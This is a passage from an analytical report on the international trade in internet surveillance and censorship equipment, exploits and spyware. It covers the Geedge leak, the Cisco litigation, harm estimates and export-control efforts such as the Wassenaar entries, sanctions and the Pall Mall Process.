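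The United States placed Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, on a trade restriction list in February 2024 for facilitating human rights abuses, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025). The US removed the company eight months later, after it promised to leave Egypt and dozens of other countries. The listing was an administrative decision, and no court has tested the evidence.

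### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations against Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, are more serious, but courts have examined them less. China banned the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 1999 and has persecuted its members since. Thirteen people sued Cisco over the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance system. They alleged that Cisco worked closely with the authorities to build it and that officials used it to identify, arrest and torture believers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

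According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, some plaintiffs said interrogators used personal information from Golden Shield databases while torturing them, and several said the abuses had killed relatives. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco had tailored its technology and marketing to the persecution of Falun Gong. That claim matters most because Cisco's ordinary routers are general-purpose equipment that any office could use.

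One piece of public evidence for it is a 2002 Cisco presentation, leaked in 2008, that listed fighting Falun Gong among the aims of the Chinese project. Cisco said the slide quoted a Chinese official and didn't reflect its own views. The presentation suggests people at Cisco knew what the police wanted, but it doesn't show that the company built anything for that purpose. Cisco called the lawsuit's allegations unfounded and offensive, according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court dismisses Falun Gong lawsuit accusing Cisco of helping China*.

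The plaintiffs can no longer get a trial on the question under the two laws they relied on. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring some claims over breaches of international law. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover people who aid and abet torture, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Fox Business gives the vote on the second point as 8–1.

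The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the Court could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Its author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The complaint is still fair, because the justices decided what the law allows people to sue for and did not decide whether the allegations against Cisco were true.

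### The Geedge leak

The best evidence about any exporter of filtering equipment comes from a September 2025 leak of 572 gigabytes of source code, customer documents and technical discussions from the Chinese company Geedge Networks and a related research laboratory. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe the leak as the first of a commercial inspection system's source code and tie the code to the Great Firewall.

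Geedge's foreign customers include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan, and Amnesty International mentions one more that investigators haven't identified. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes the exports as a systematic effort by the Chinese government to equip other states. Geedge has close links to Chinese state research, but its sales also look like ordinary business, with contracts, customer support and local partners.

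Pakistan is the best-documented case. Its first national filter, from 2018, used Sandvine equipment, and Geedge supplied the replacement in 2023. According to a status report in the leak, dated 8 December 2023, the new system was in place at an internet gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a landing station for undersea cables, and 650,000 web addresses had been entered into it. It can block websites as well as VPNs, which hide a user's destinations inside an encrypted connection.

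In Myanmar, which has been under military rule since 2021, the leak describes Geedge equipment in 26 data centres and real-time surveillance of some 33.4 million users, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. The 33.4 million figure comes from the activist group Justice For Myanmar and measures how many people the system could watch, not how many the military investigated. Pakistan's separate interception system can monitor over four million people at once, which is also a measure of capacity.

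The customers don't fully control the system they bought. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that Geedge employees manage it remotely from China and that the company shares data on its customers' internet users with students at the laboratory. Sheffey and colleagues found a file of website names that appears to come from taps on a live network, and its label contains Geedge's code for Ethiopia.

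Sheffey and colleagues also checked the leak against their own measurements of censorship. They extracted 6.9 million working website domains and tested each 25 times from inside four countries. Pakistan blocked 113,796 of them, China 218,339, Myanmar 3,131 and Algeria 299.

These numbers don't measure how many sites Geedge's equipment blocks. The researchers warn that a domain's presence in the leak doesn't mean a customer censored it, because block lists are rare in the files. Algeria isn't a known customer, yet it blocked some of the same sites, so finding a leaked domain blocked in a country doesn't show that Geedge's equipment blocked it. Not all of the blocking is political, since one file of adult websites accounts for 24,219 of the blocked domains.

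The leak and the measurements are strong evidence that Geedge sold national censorship systems and that its customers censor the internet heavily. The evidence connecting its equipment to arrests is much weaker. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story about corruption, the authorities questioned people he had contacted, even those he had spoken to on WhatsApp. He now goes months without speaking to his family.

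WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so the interception system Amnesty describes couldn't have read them, but it might still have been possible to work out whom he was contacting. Philippin and Suc describe a Nexa product that identifies a person's WhatsApp and Signal contacts without reading the messages. Former Nexa executives later bought Datafusion, which supplied Pakistan's monitoring centre. But there is no public evidence that Pakistan has the Nexa product, and an informer or a seized phone could have revealed the same contacts.

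### What the trade is worth

The most quoted figure for the surveillance industry is $5 billion a year. Jerry Lucas, whose company organises the industry's main trade fairs, gave it in 2011. He had an interest in making the business look large. His figure also covered much more than network equipment sold to repressive governments, including hacking tools and systems for American and European police. That makes it too broad to use as an estimate here, and its age is a further problem.

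Licence figures from the European Union are more reliable, but they do not measure sales. EU reports on cyber-surveillance exports must give the number of licence applications, their destinations and the decisions, but not the value of the goods. In 2017 a group of European journalists obtained figures from 17 of the 28 member states, which had approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14. France and Italy, the home countries of Nexa and Hacking Team, were among the states that gave no figures. An approval may cover anything from a spare part to a national system, and the exporter may never complete the sale.

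The remaining evidence is from individual companies and contracts. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* puts Geedge's revenue at $11.1 million in 2018 and $18.5 million in 2021. These figures include its work inside China, so its exports were smaller. We can learn very little from the total revenue of companies with mostly ordinary customers. Blue Coat's annual sales were nearly $500 million when its filters were found in Syria, and the equipment the Dubai distributor ordered was worth about 0.3 percent of that.

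Contract values also vary. The Belarus deal was worth $2.5 million and Egypt's Cerebro system about €10 million. Pakistan reportedly redirected five billion rupees ($17.9 million) to a national internet project in November 2023. Amnesty International cites this in connection with the new filter, but the money may also have paid for other things.

A rough estimate can start from these contracts. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes about 60 countries as not free. A few of them, including China, make most of their own equipment. The table is based on the assumption that each of the remaining countries replaces its foreign equipment every five years and pays 15 percent of the purchase price annually for support.

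| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buying from abroad | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Cost of equipment for each | $5 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Equipment sales per year | $40 million | $200 million | $720 million |
| Support per year | $30 million | $150 million | $540 million |
| **Total per year** | **$70 million** | **$350 million** | **$1.26 billion** |

The low cost estimate is twice the Belarus contract. The central estimate is slightly above the Pakistani figure. This may be too high for an average country, since Pakistan has over 200 million people, but the Pakistani figure leaves out telephone interception, which Pakistan's operators had to buy separately. The high estimate allows for governments that buy overlapping systems from several sellers.

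Geedge's accounts suggest that the central estimate is somewhat high. The estimate implies spending of $7 million a year per country, or $28 million for Geedge's four named foreign customers. The company's total revenue in 2021 was a third less than that, although it hadn't yet equipped Pakistan. A few hundred million dollars a year is a reasonable guess, which would make this trade about as large as the exploit market. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) said that governments had little idea which companies were exporting what to whom, and there is still too little public data for a much better estimate.

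### The sellers' defences

Sellers often say their equipment is general-purpose. This is largely true of Blue Coat's filters and much of what Sandvine and Cisco make, but it does not describe Eagle well, because Amesys developed Eagle for a dictator who wanted to monitor a whole country. Amesys says it made the deal during a diplomatic thaw, with a government that wanted to fight terrorism, and that it broke no law. Libya probably did want to fight terrorism, but its record of torturing opponents was public knowledge in 2007, and the man who represented it in the deal was a convicted terrorist.

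In its defence, Nexa Technologies (2024) says that the system it sold Egypt collects only metadata (which internet address connects to which server), not the content of messages or a precise location. It says this is why the appeal court dropped the charges. But metadata is enough to identify someone who visits a banned website. Philippin and Suc also report that French investigators thought Nexa had played down its products' capabilities in licence applications, compared with its contracts and brochures.

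Amesys and Nexa have better grounds for claiming official approval. A former agent of the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, told a judge that Amesys had kept the agency informed as the Libyan deal progressed. The French state also gave Nexa contracts worth at least €11 million between 2014 and 2020, while judges were investigating the business. French officials therefore share the blame, but their involvement makes it harder for the sellers to argue that nobody could have foreseen how Libya would use Eagle.

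The claim that a reseller diverted the goods is sometimes true. Blue Coat's distributor lied about where the filters were going, and the US government punished the distributor. But the filters automatically sent status messages back to Blue Coat, so the company could have discovered the problem before activists did. Blue Coat said that it didn't monitor where the messages came from. Nexa has less of an excuse, because its owner set up a sister company in Dubai that could export without a French licence. Salies told investigators that the French authorities knew about the Dubai company and hadn't objected.

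Component makers are less directly involved. Geedge's system in Pakistan relied on software licensing technology from the French company Thales and hardware from the American company Niagara Networks. Baumann (2025) reports the European links in *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes*, under a headline about EU firms aiding the exports. Amnesty says the Geedge software wouldn't run without the Thales component. But that component enforced Geedge's own software licences, and Geedge could probably have replaced it with something similar. Niagara's hardware was already in Pakistan from the Sandvine system.

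Sellers have a stronger case when they say that someone else would have made the sale. Sandvine pulled out of Pakistan in 2023, and Geedge replaced it the same year with a system that could do more. Early versions of that system reused Sandvine's equipment. American restrictions can't have caused the switch, because they came in February 2024, when Geedge's system was already running. Nexa says that Egypt removed its product around 2019 and replaced it with others.

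However, The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology their governments hadn't had before. Those sales may have made more difference than the one in Pakistan, at least until a competitor could have offered the same thing. A government without a filter can also shut down the internet altogether, as Myanmar's military has done. A shutdown does more immediate damage, but it is hard to keep up for years because it also hurts banks, businesses and the government itself. A filter lets a government censor for years with less harm to itself and the economy.

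The argument that a competitor would have made the sale anyway is weakest for the first seller. If Eagle really was the first system of its kind, Libya couldn't have bought an equivalent in 2007. Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, so a four-year delay would have prevented it from ever having such a system. It would still have had informers, telephone taps and torture, but its security services would have found it harder to search the whole country's emails for people to arrest.

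## Comparing the two trades and the controls on them

### The 2012 dispute over exploit sales

In March 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, urged Congress to consider zero-day sales in its debate on cybersecurity. The French firm VUPEN had just broken into Google's Chrome browser at a security conference and refused to tell Google how. The EFF argued that researchers make the internet less safe when they sell flaws to buyers who won't fix them, and that governments that buy flaws share the blame. A government can quietly protect its most important systems while everyone else stays exposed, which the EFF called "security for the 1%". It wanted any new law to ban secret government operations that didn't help get flaws fixed.

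Ben Nagy, who worked for exploit sellers, objected in *Sympathy for the Devil*, a post to the Dailydave mailing list for security researchers (Nagy, 2012). He argued that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has found it, so an exploit that never leaks doesn't affect anyone's safety. In his view, ordinary users would suffer only if someone caught the exploit in use, worked out how it functioned and then used a $100,000 tool on people whom fake antivirus software would fool just as well. He thought the law was the fair test of a seller's ethics, and the law allowed the sales.

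Michal Zalewski, another security researcher, thought the EFF had a point. Zalewski (2012) argued that governments racing to stockpile flaws increase the number that are known but unfixed, and that they can outbid any other buyer with public money. Nagy (2012) replied that this argument assumes that governments are the only important hoarders and that two parties can't hold the same flaw. If a criminal already has a flaw, a government's purchase of it doesn't increase the total.

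He also denied that repressive regimes relied on zero-days. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, they sent their targets ordinary malware disguised as a photo, used their control of phone companies and internet cafes, or turned to informers. He said anyone who wanted to go after the real tools of repression should look at Blue Coat, Cisco and the spyware FinFisher, and joked that most such companies had lobbyists.

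That suggestion worried Haroon Meer (2012), who ran a security firm. He argued that if campaigners persuaded a government to shut down a company that sold interception software to despots, the despots could still use Wireshark, a free program for recording network traffic. Legislators might then ban free tools too. Don Bailey (2012) feared that regulation would push exploit sales further underground and encourage governments to regulate programming in general.

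The EFF said its critics had misread it. *Clarifying the record from EFF* (Trevor Timm, 2012) explains that it wanted limits on the government and regarded restrictions on writing code and offering it to the government as presumptively unconstitutional. Adriel Desautels of Netragard, one of the sellers, went further and said the exploit market should be regulated, comparing exploits to bullets in a message to the list (2012). The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian proposed making sellers report the buyer, seller and price of each deal, according to SC Media.

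Coruna has since undermined Nagy's first argument, because criminals obtained this expensive iPhone exploit kit and used it to rob ordinary people, although patches existed by then. Nagy's argument about repressive governments was stronger, since neither Eagle in Libya nor Blue Coat's filters in Syria needed a zero-day. Most of the evidence that governments were using spyware such as Pegasus against journalists came later. Zalewski conceded during the dispute that zero-days did not directly threaten most users but mattered a great deal in some settings, and that still seems right.

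### Exploits, spyware and equipment side by side

Nagy's list of tools included both spyware and network equipment, while others count spyware as part of the exploit trade. Spyware has a separate column here because assigning it to either trade would largely determine which one looks worse.

| | Exploits | Spyware | Surveillance and filtering equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent each year | About $200 million | Unknown; NSO's revenue alone was $243 million in 2020 | A few hundred million dollars |
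| People reached | Few while the buyer keeps the exploit secret, possibly many after a leak | About 1,400 in the best-known attack | Whole populations, including 33.4 million users in Myanmar |
| Severity per person | Varies from unnoticed spying to stolen savings | High, because the operator can read the whole phone | Low for most people, very high for anyone arrested because of it |
| Selectivity | High for the first buyer, low for criminals | High | Low for blocking, high for searches |
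| Duration | Until the target installs a patch | Often short, but the operator can infect the phone again | Years |
| Risk of spread | High, because code is easy to copy | High for the exploits inside it | Low, because a network operator has to install it |
| Ease of replacing the seller | Hard for the newest phones | Fairly easy | Easy now, hard in 2007 |
| Evidence that a sale caused harm | Weak | Strong for intrusion, weaker for arrests | Strong for censorship, weaker for arrests |

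Hacking can target a single person, which can be good or bad. Police who hack one suspect's phone leave everyone else alone, but a secret police force can use the same precision against an important journalist. Filters block a news site even for people who have never criticised the government. Most of those people lose access every day without becoming a case that investigators could document.

The table also shows why the two trades are hard to compare. Equipment does modest harm to a huge number of people, spyware does grave harm to relatively few, and exploits can do almost no harm until somebody loses control of them.

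### How the ranking changes

The comparison needs a common unit, however crude. Suppose one point is the harm that a national filter or interception system does in a year to the average person living under it. The rest of the calculation uses these assumptions:

- Imported equipment affects 100 million people. This is cautious, since Pakistan alone has more than twice as many people.
- Spyware infects 10,000 people a year, at 2,000 points each. Buyers spend $500 million on it, about twice NSO's 2020 revenue.
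- Exploits used outside spyware harm 50,000 people a year, at 200 points each, mostly through theft by criminals with leaked kits. This leaves out governments spying on each other, because people who disagree about the governments will also disagree about the harm.

The number of victims and the points for spyware and exploits are guesses. The last two columns also depend on an estimate of what buyers would do if sellers refused them. If every equipment seller refused, governments might still do half as much harm through shutdowns, informers and home-made filters. If only one refused, a rival would make the sale nine times out of ten. For spyware, the figures come from the earlier example, in which one seller's refusal spared ten of 100 targets and a general refusal spared 40. For other exploits, 80 percent of the harm depends on somebody selling, and the buyer has a 25 percent chance of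 finding a substitute.

| Trade | Total harm (points) | Harm per dollar spent | Prevented if only that seller refuses | Prevented if every seller refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and filtering equipment | 100 million | 0.29 | 5 million | 50 million |
| Spyware | 20 million | 0.04 | 2 million | 8 million |
| Exploits used outside spyware | 10 million | 0.05 | 6 million | 8 million |

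Equipment does the most total harm, followed by spyware and then exploits. Exploits do more harm per dollar than spyware because buyers spend less on them. If each seller is held responsible only for the harm that its own refusal to sell would have prevented, exploits rank slightly above equipment.

The narrow lead means little, because a small change in the guesses would reverse it. The twentyfold fall in the figure for equipment matters more, and reflects what happened in Pakistan, where Geedge replaced Sandvine in the same year. For a first seller like Amesys, with no rival ready to replace it, half the harm would have depended on its decision to sell.

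Equipment's lead in total harm is more secure, but not certain. Spyware would match it only if one infection did as much harm as a year of filtering does to 10,000 people. Exploits would match it if leaked kits harmed 500,000 people a year instead of 50,000. That is plausible, because Coruna and DarkSword have already appeared on hijacked websites and in a large advertising operation. A worm like those built on EternalBlue could push the exploit figure far higher in a single year, although the EternalBlue case involved no sale.

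Some people will reject the whole calculation because it lets many small losses outweigh a few terrible ones. Anyone who thinks no number of blocked websites can match one exile's murder should rank spyware as more harmful, though the evidence tying spyware to killings is weak. But police also use network equipment to look for people to arrest. If it led to the arrest of one in every 100,000 of the 100 million people each year, that would be 1,000 arrests.

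Harm per dollar is the least useful of the three measures. If AI cut spending on exploits to $80 million while the harm stayed the same, their harm per dollar would rise to 0.125, though no victim would be worse off. The measure mainly helps in judging which tools a poor government can afford. If the reported $17.9 million was the full price of Pakistan's filter, it cost about nine cents per inhabitant.

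### Whether spyware's victims count against the exploit seller

Even if all of spyware's harm were attributed to the exploit trade, equipment would still rank first in both total harm and harm per dollar. Exploits would total 30 million points, less than a third of the figure for equipment. Divided by the $200 million spent on exploits, that is 0.15 points per dollar, about half the figure for equipment.

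Blaming exploit sellers for all the harm done with spyware would be too harsh, because spyware vendors write some of their own exploits. Where the vendor did buy one, the money paid is a poor measure of the seller's responsibility. Hacking Team's exploit deals came to only about 5 percent of its revenue, but if the spyware could reach a careful dissident's phone only through a purchased exploit, removing either product would have stopped the attack. The exploit seller and the spyware vendor are then each responsible for all of the counterfactual harm, so their shares add up to more than 100 percent.

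Spyware vendors and exploit sellers still differ in what they know about their customers. A spyware vendor chooses its government customers, trains their staff and may keep the system running for years. Vitaliy Toropov, the freelancer who supplied Hacking Team, knew that his customer sold spyware, but a researcher who sells through two brokers may not know even that about the final buyer. The harm should therefore count against an exploit seller who knowingly supplies a vendor with a record of abuse. It should count much less against a seller whose broker lied about the buyer, and hardly at all against one whose exploit the vendor could easily have replaced.

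Governments can also pursue their critics abroad without spyware. Freedom House has identified 48 governments that target exiles and refugees in other countries. At least 19 of them use commercial spyware, and more probably do, since governments hide such purchases.

### Where each trade can be stopped

Network equipment looks much easier to control than exploits. It consists mostly of physical goods, has to be installed at a telephone company, and depends on updates and technical support for years afterwards. A seller that withdraws support can make an installed system steadily less useful. Blue Coat's filters in Syria also sent status messages back to the company.

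SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results against spyware and other surveillance tools, but that controlling transfers of software and technical data takes skills, such as digital forensics, that licensing authorities may lack. An exploit, for example, can be emailed across a border. Some surveillance software stays on the seller's servers, where customers log in to use it, and countries disagree about whether this counts as an export, according to WorldECR (2025).

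But a control that is easy to enforce may still prevent little harm. If a Western country blocks a shipment of filtering equipment, the buyer may just get it from China, which makes such equipment and has no reason to follow Western export policy. By contrast, only a few hundred people can produce the best exploits. Until AI makes their skills common, stopping one skilled supplier can leave a buyer without exploits for months.

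### What the 2013 Wassenaar entries cover

The main international lists of controlled technology come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States and Russia but not China or Israel. Members agree on which military and dual-use goods should need an export licence, and each applies the lists through its own laws. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, count at least 22 other states, including Israel, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, that use Wassenaar's dual-use list or the European Union's version of it. Pakistan and Kazakhstan are also Geedge customers, which is consistent with their export rules because the lists do not restrict imports.

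In December 2013 the members added an entry on intrusion software, which Britain had proposed, and one on network surveillance, which France had proposed after the Amesys scandal.

The first entry defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. The second part of this definition describes most exploits. But the entry controls the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the intrusion software itself. A government can therefore license the control system that a police force uses to run spyware without requiring a licence every time the police infect a phone.

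The second entry covers equipment for networks as large as a country's internet backbone. To qualify, a system must analyse the content of traffic, extract and index selected data, search it by identifiers such as names or email addresses, and map people's relationships. The entry excludes equipment designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

| Product | Likely treatment under the 2013 entries |
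|---|---|
| Eagle, if sold today | Covered, if it mapped relationships as well as searching emails |
| A filter that only blocks websites | Not covered |
| The control system for Pegasus | Covered |
| A finished exploit | The code is generally not covered |
| Unpublished know-how for writing the exploit | Covered |
| Free, published tools such as Wireshark | Exempt |

The exemption for published software partly addresses Meer's worry about free tools. A bigger weakness is that the entry omits the most common form of network censorship, so a company can sell a government a filter that blocks every opposition newspaper without needing a licence under this entry.

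The European Union has tried to fill some of the gaps with a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials require a licence for unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for repression. But the rule applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it does not obviously cover a filter that only blocks. Wassenaar has no human rights recommendation for dual-use exports, although it has one for conventional weapons. Bromley and Brockmann note that EU governments, by contrast, must refuse a licence for goods going to a foreign army or police force if there is a clear risk of internal repression.

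### The American draft rule of 2015

The phrase about development technology caused most of the trouble with the intrusion software entry. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reported that the controls' drafters did not intend to catch legitimate security research, but the group still saw reason for concern. A researcher in Boston who explains a new flaw to a colleague in Berlin may be exporting the know-how that an exploit writer needs. In 2015 the digital rights group Access Now judged both entries narrowly tailored, but warned that governments would have to apply them carefully to avoid a chilling effect.

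The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. Officials would by default have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities. A multinational company might have needed a licence to share details of an attack with its own foreign staff, and a researcher might have needed one to report a flaw to a foreign software maker.

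The department received almost 300 comments. Vagle, in *The Risks of Regulating Zero-Days*, argued that the draft was broader than the Wassenaar text and could conceivably cover general programming tools such as compilers and even text editors. That overstated the draft's reach, since the controls were meant for specially designed tools. His main argument was stronger: defenders learn by attacking their own systems, so a rule that slows the exchange of exploits also slows repairs. He suggested making software companies liable for unreasonably buggy products, which would give them a reason to spend more on security.

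The computer scientist Sergey Bratus had made a similar case to the European Parliament two months before the draft. Bratus (2015) wrote that researchers use an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and that a "zero-day" is simply a result nobody knew before. He published his own exploits openly, but much of his work built on discoveries by people who worked for private employers. If lawmakers regulated "sales", they would have to decide whether a contractor who delivers an exploit to a client has sold one. Bratus wanted governments to instead regulate software that gathers and transmits people's data without their consent.

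His proposal fits spyware well, because spyware is designed to steal data. It would do little about raw exploits, since an agency that buys a good one can usually write the data-collecting part itself. That gap may be acceptable if the aim is to stop sales to governments with few engineers.

The United States withdrew the draft and took the issue back to the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The final American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entries. It lets companies send most of the listed items to most countries without a licence, but generally requires one for government customers in countries that raise security concerns or are under an arms embargo. It also requires a licence if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item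 to break into a computer without its owner's permission.

The researchers won most of the argument, and the American rule came to depend much more on who the customer was. The rule is therefore more useful against a careless company than a dishonest one, because a middleman can always name a harmless customer.

### Sanctions on Operation Zero

Sanctions avoid the problem of defining an exploit. A government names a person or company and forbids dealings with them, whatever they sell. On 24 February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had bought Peter Williams's stolen exploits. It also sanctioned the firm's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and entities, according to MLex's *Exploit broker network sanctioned by US* (2026).

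The sanctions freeze any property the targets have under American jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They also apply to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. On the same day, the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, naming Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

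Under the sanctions, an American who sells an exploit to Operation Zero now risks punishment even if no export list covers it. Very few researchers face this legal risk. The sanctions may also deter foreign banks and sellers from dealing with the broker if they want to keep doing business with the United States. But the sanctions came too late to stop Williams, whose thefts were already illegal, and Operation Zero, which claims to sell only to Russians, probably has little American property to freeze. No public evidence shows how much the sanctions have reduced its purchases.

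The legal basis is also narrower than it looks. The intellectual property law punishes the theft of American trade secrets that threatens American interests, so it would not help a Ukrainian or Salvadoran victim of an exploit that a broker had bought lawfully from its author. The Treasury has broader powers over malicious cyber activity, but in this case it also stressed the theft of tools built for the US government and its allies.

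Sandvine, in the equipment trade, is the best example of a named company changing its behaviour. It promised to leave Egypt and dozens of other countries to get off an American trade restriction list. It needed to keep its ordinary customers. Operation Zero has much less to lose, and Intellexa has survived sanctions for years.

A product can also move to a new company under a new name, as Eagle did after the Amesys scandal. Sanctions based on ownership would cover a subsidiary, but they could miss a new firm with a different owner and the same engineers until officials noticed it and sanctioned it too.

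### Fidler's proposal and Martin's reply

In *Zero Progress on Zero-Days*, law professor Mailyn Fidler (2024) argues that in the decade after 2014, repeated failures to control zero-days and spyware allowed a global market in ready-made surveillance software to develop. She recommends that governments rely more on export controls and sanctions aimed at specific bad actors instead of particular technologies. She also wants willing countries to work together without trying to force existing international bodies to solve the problem, and wants governments to be more open about their own use of spyware.

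Brian Martin, a security researcher, thinks almost none of this would work. In a reply on his blog, *Almost Zero Value in “Zero Progress on Zero-Days”; a Rebuttal*, he argues that people who write exploits to sell won't obey export controls, and that most state hackers write exploits for their own use. Punishing bad actors means identifying them, finding them and usually persuading another country to arrest them, which has succeeded with only a small share of offenders. Countries can also refuse to join any agreement, and those that join will exempt their own agencies. He also rejects the comparison with conventional weapons, because a gun has to be carried to its target while a zero-day works against any exposed device in the world.

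Martin is right about the exemptions. The Pall Mall Process, described below, leaves out hacking tools that governments develop themselves, and the largest known buyers are among its supporters. He is also right that hidden sellers are hard to punish. For example, public accounts don't explain how a South Korean broker got Williams's code.

His claim that sellers will ignore the rules is too sweeping. It fits thieves and anonymous freelancers, but L3Harris and similar contractors depend on government work and would risk losing it if they openly broke export law. Desautels even asked for regulation. Governments can also sanction a seller they can name without arresting anyone, and Operation Zero was publishing price lists under its own name. Fidler's approach therefore seems better suited to the visible firms that connect researchers with governments than to everyone who can write an exploit.

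Restricting sales by customer also makes sense for equipment, where lists of controlled technologies have left out ordinary filters. A government that can't write a good definition of a repressive filter can still forbid its companies to supply Myanmar's military. China is again the difficulty, because a coalition of countries could deny Geedge Western components but probably couldn't stop its sales.

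Brokers and resellers hide sales, but vendors also depend on them to reach new customers, so the Atlantic Council, in its study of middlemen, sees them as another point of leverage. It compares them with dealers in diamonds and critical minerals, who face demands to identify their customers and disclose who really owns a business. Such rules would help officials work out whom to sanction and give them the kind of information that Soghoian asked for in 2012.

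### The Pall Mall Process

The main international effort to control commercial hacking tools is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in 2024. It covers spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. Network filters are not among its three main categories, but Bromley and Brockmann argue that its early working definitions suggest a wider scope that could include monitoring centres like Pakistan's.

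In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process produced a voluntary code for governments, which 27 countries have now endorsed. They promise, among other things, to use export controls to reduce the risk of irresponsible use. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, have not endorsed the code, and neither has Spain. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools.

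On 11 November 2026 the process adopted guidelines under which companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 43 countries attended the meeting but only 14 governments, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed the text. At least 13 of the 27 governments behind the earlier code therefore did not endorse it, and they haven't made their reasons clear.

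The guidelines carry no penalties. Rights groups had wanted more, including compulsory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable its product remotely, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). A kill switch would be far more useful for spyware, which usually needs the vendor's continuing help, than for a raw exploit, because a capable buyer could remove the switch from the exploit.

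There is little sign so far that the code has changed what governments do. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), a report from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, found almost no evidence of changed behaviour among the countries that had signed. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of them, including the United States, France and Italy. The accord's members make the products that spyware vendors attack, so they have an interest in tougher rules. But Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that nobody has a clear way to track what governments do, so the accord's finding would be hard to disprove.

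Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former United Nations human rights expert, has a more basic objection. She told Panagiotopoulos that the process encourages states to use spyware by describing how they can use it responsibly. The risk is real, particularly if vendors start advertising their compliance with guidelines that nobody enforces. But dozens of countries had bought spyware without such encouragement, and it may be easier to limit how a government uses spyware it already owns than to make it give the spyware up. Lawfare raises the same doubt Bailey raised in 2012, that government action may push the trade underground instead of changing it.

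Members of the process can apply the most pressure through their own spending. American agencies probably make between a third and four-fifths of the world's exploit purchases, based on the range used earlier to estimate the market. If they bought only from firms that followed the guidelines and disclosed their other customers, many sellers would have to choose between the American government and its rivals. The United States could do this without the agreement of Israel or India. Starks reports that Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre has called for binding conditions of this kind on government purchases. Purchasing rules would do nothing about national filters, because the governments that buy them want to censor.
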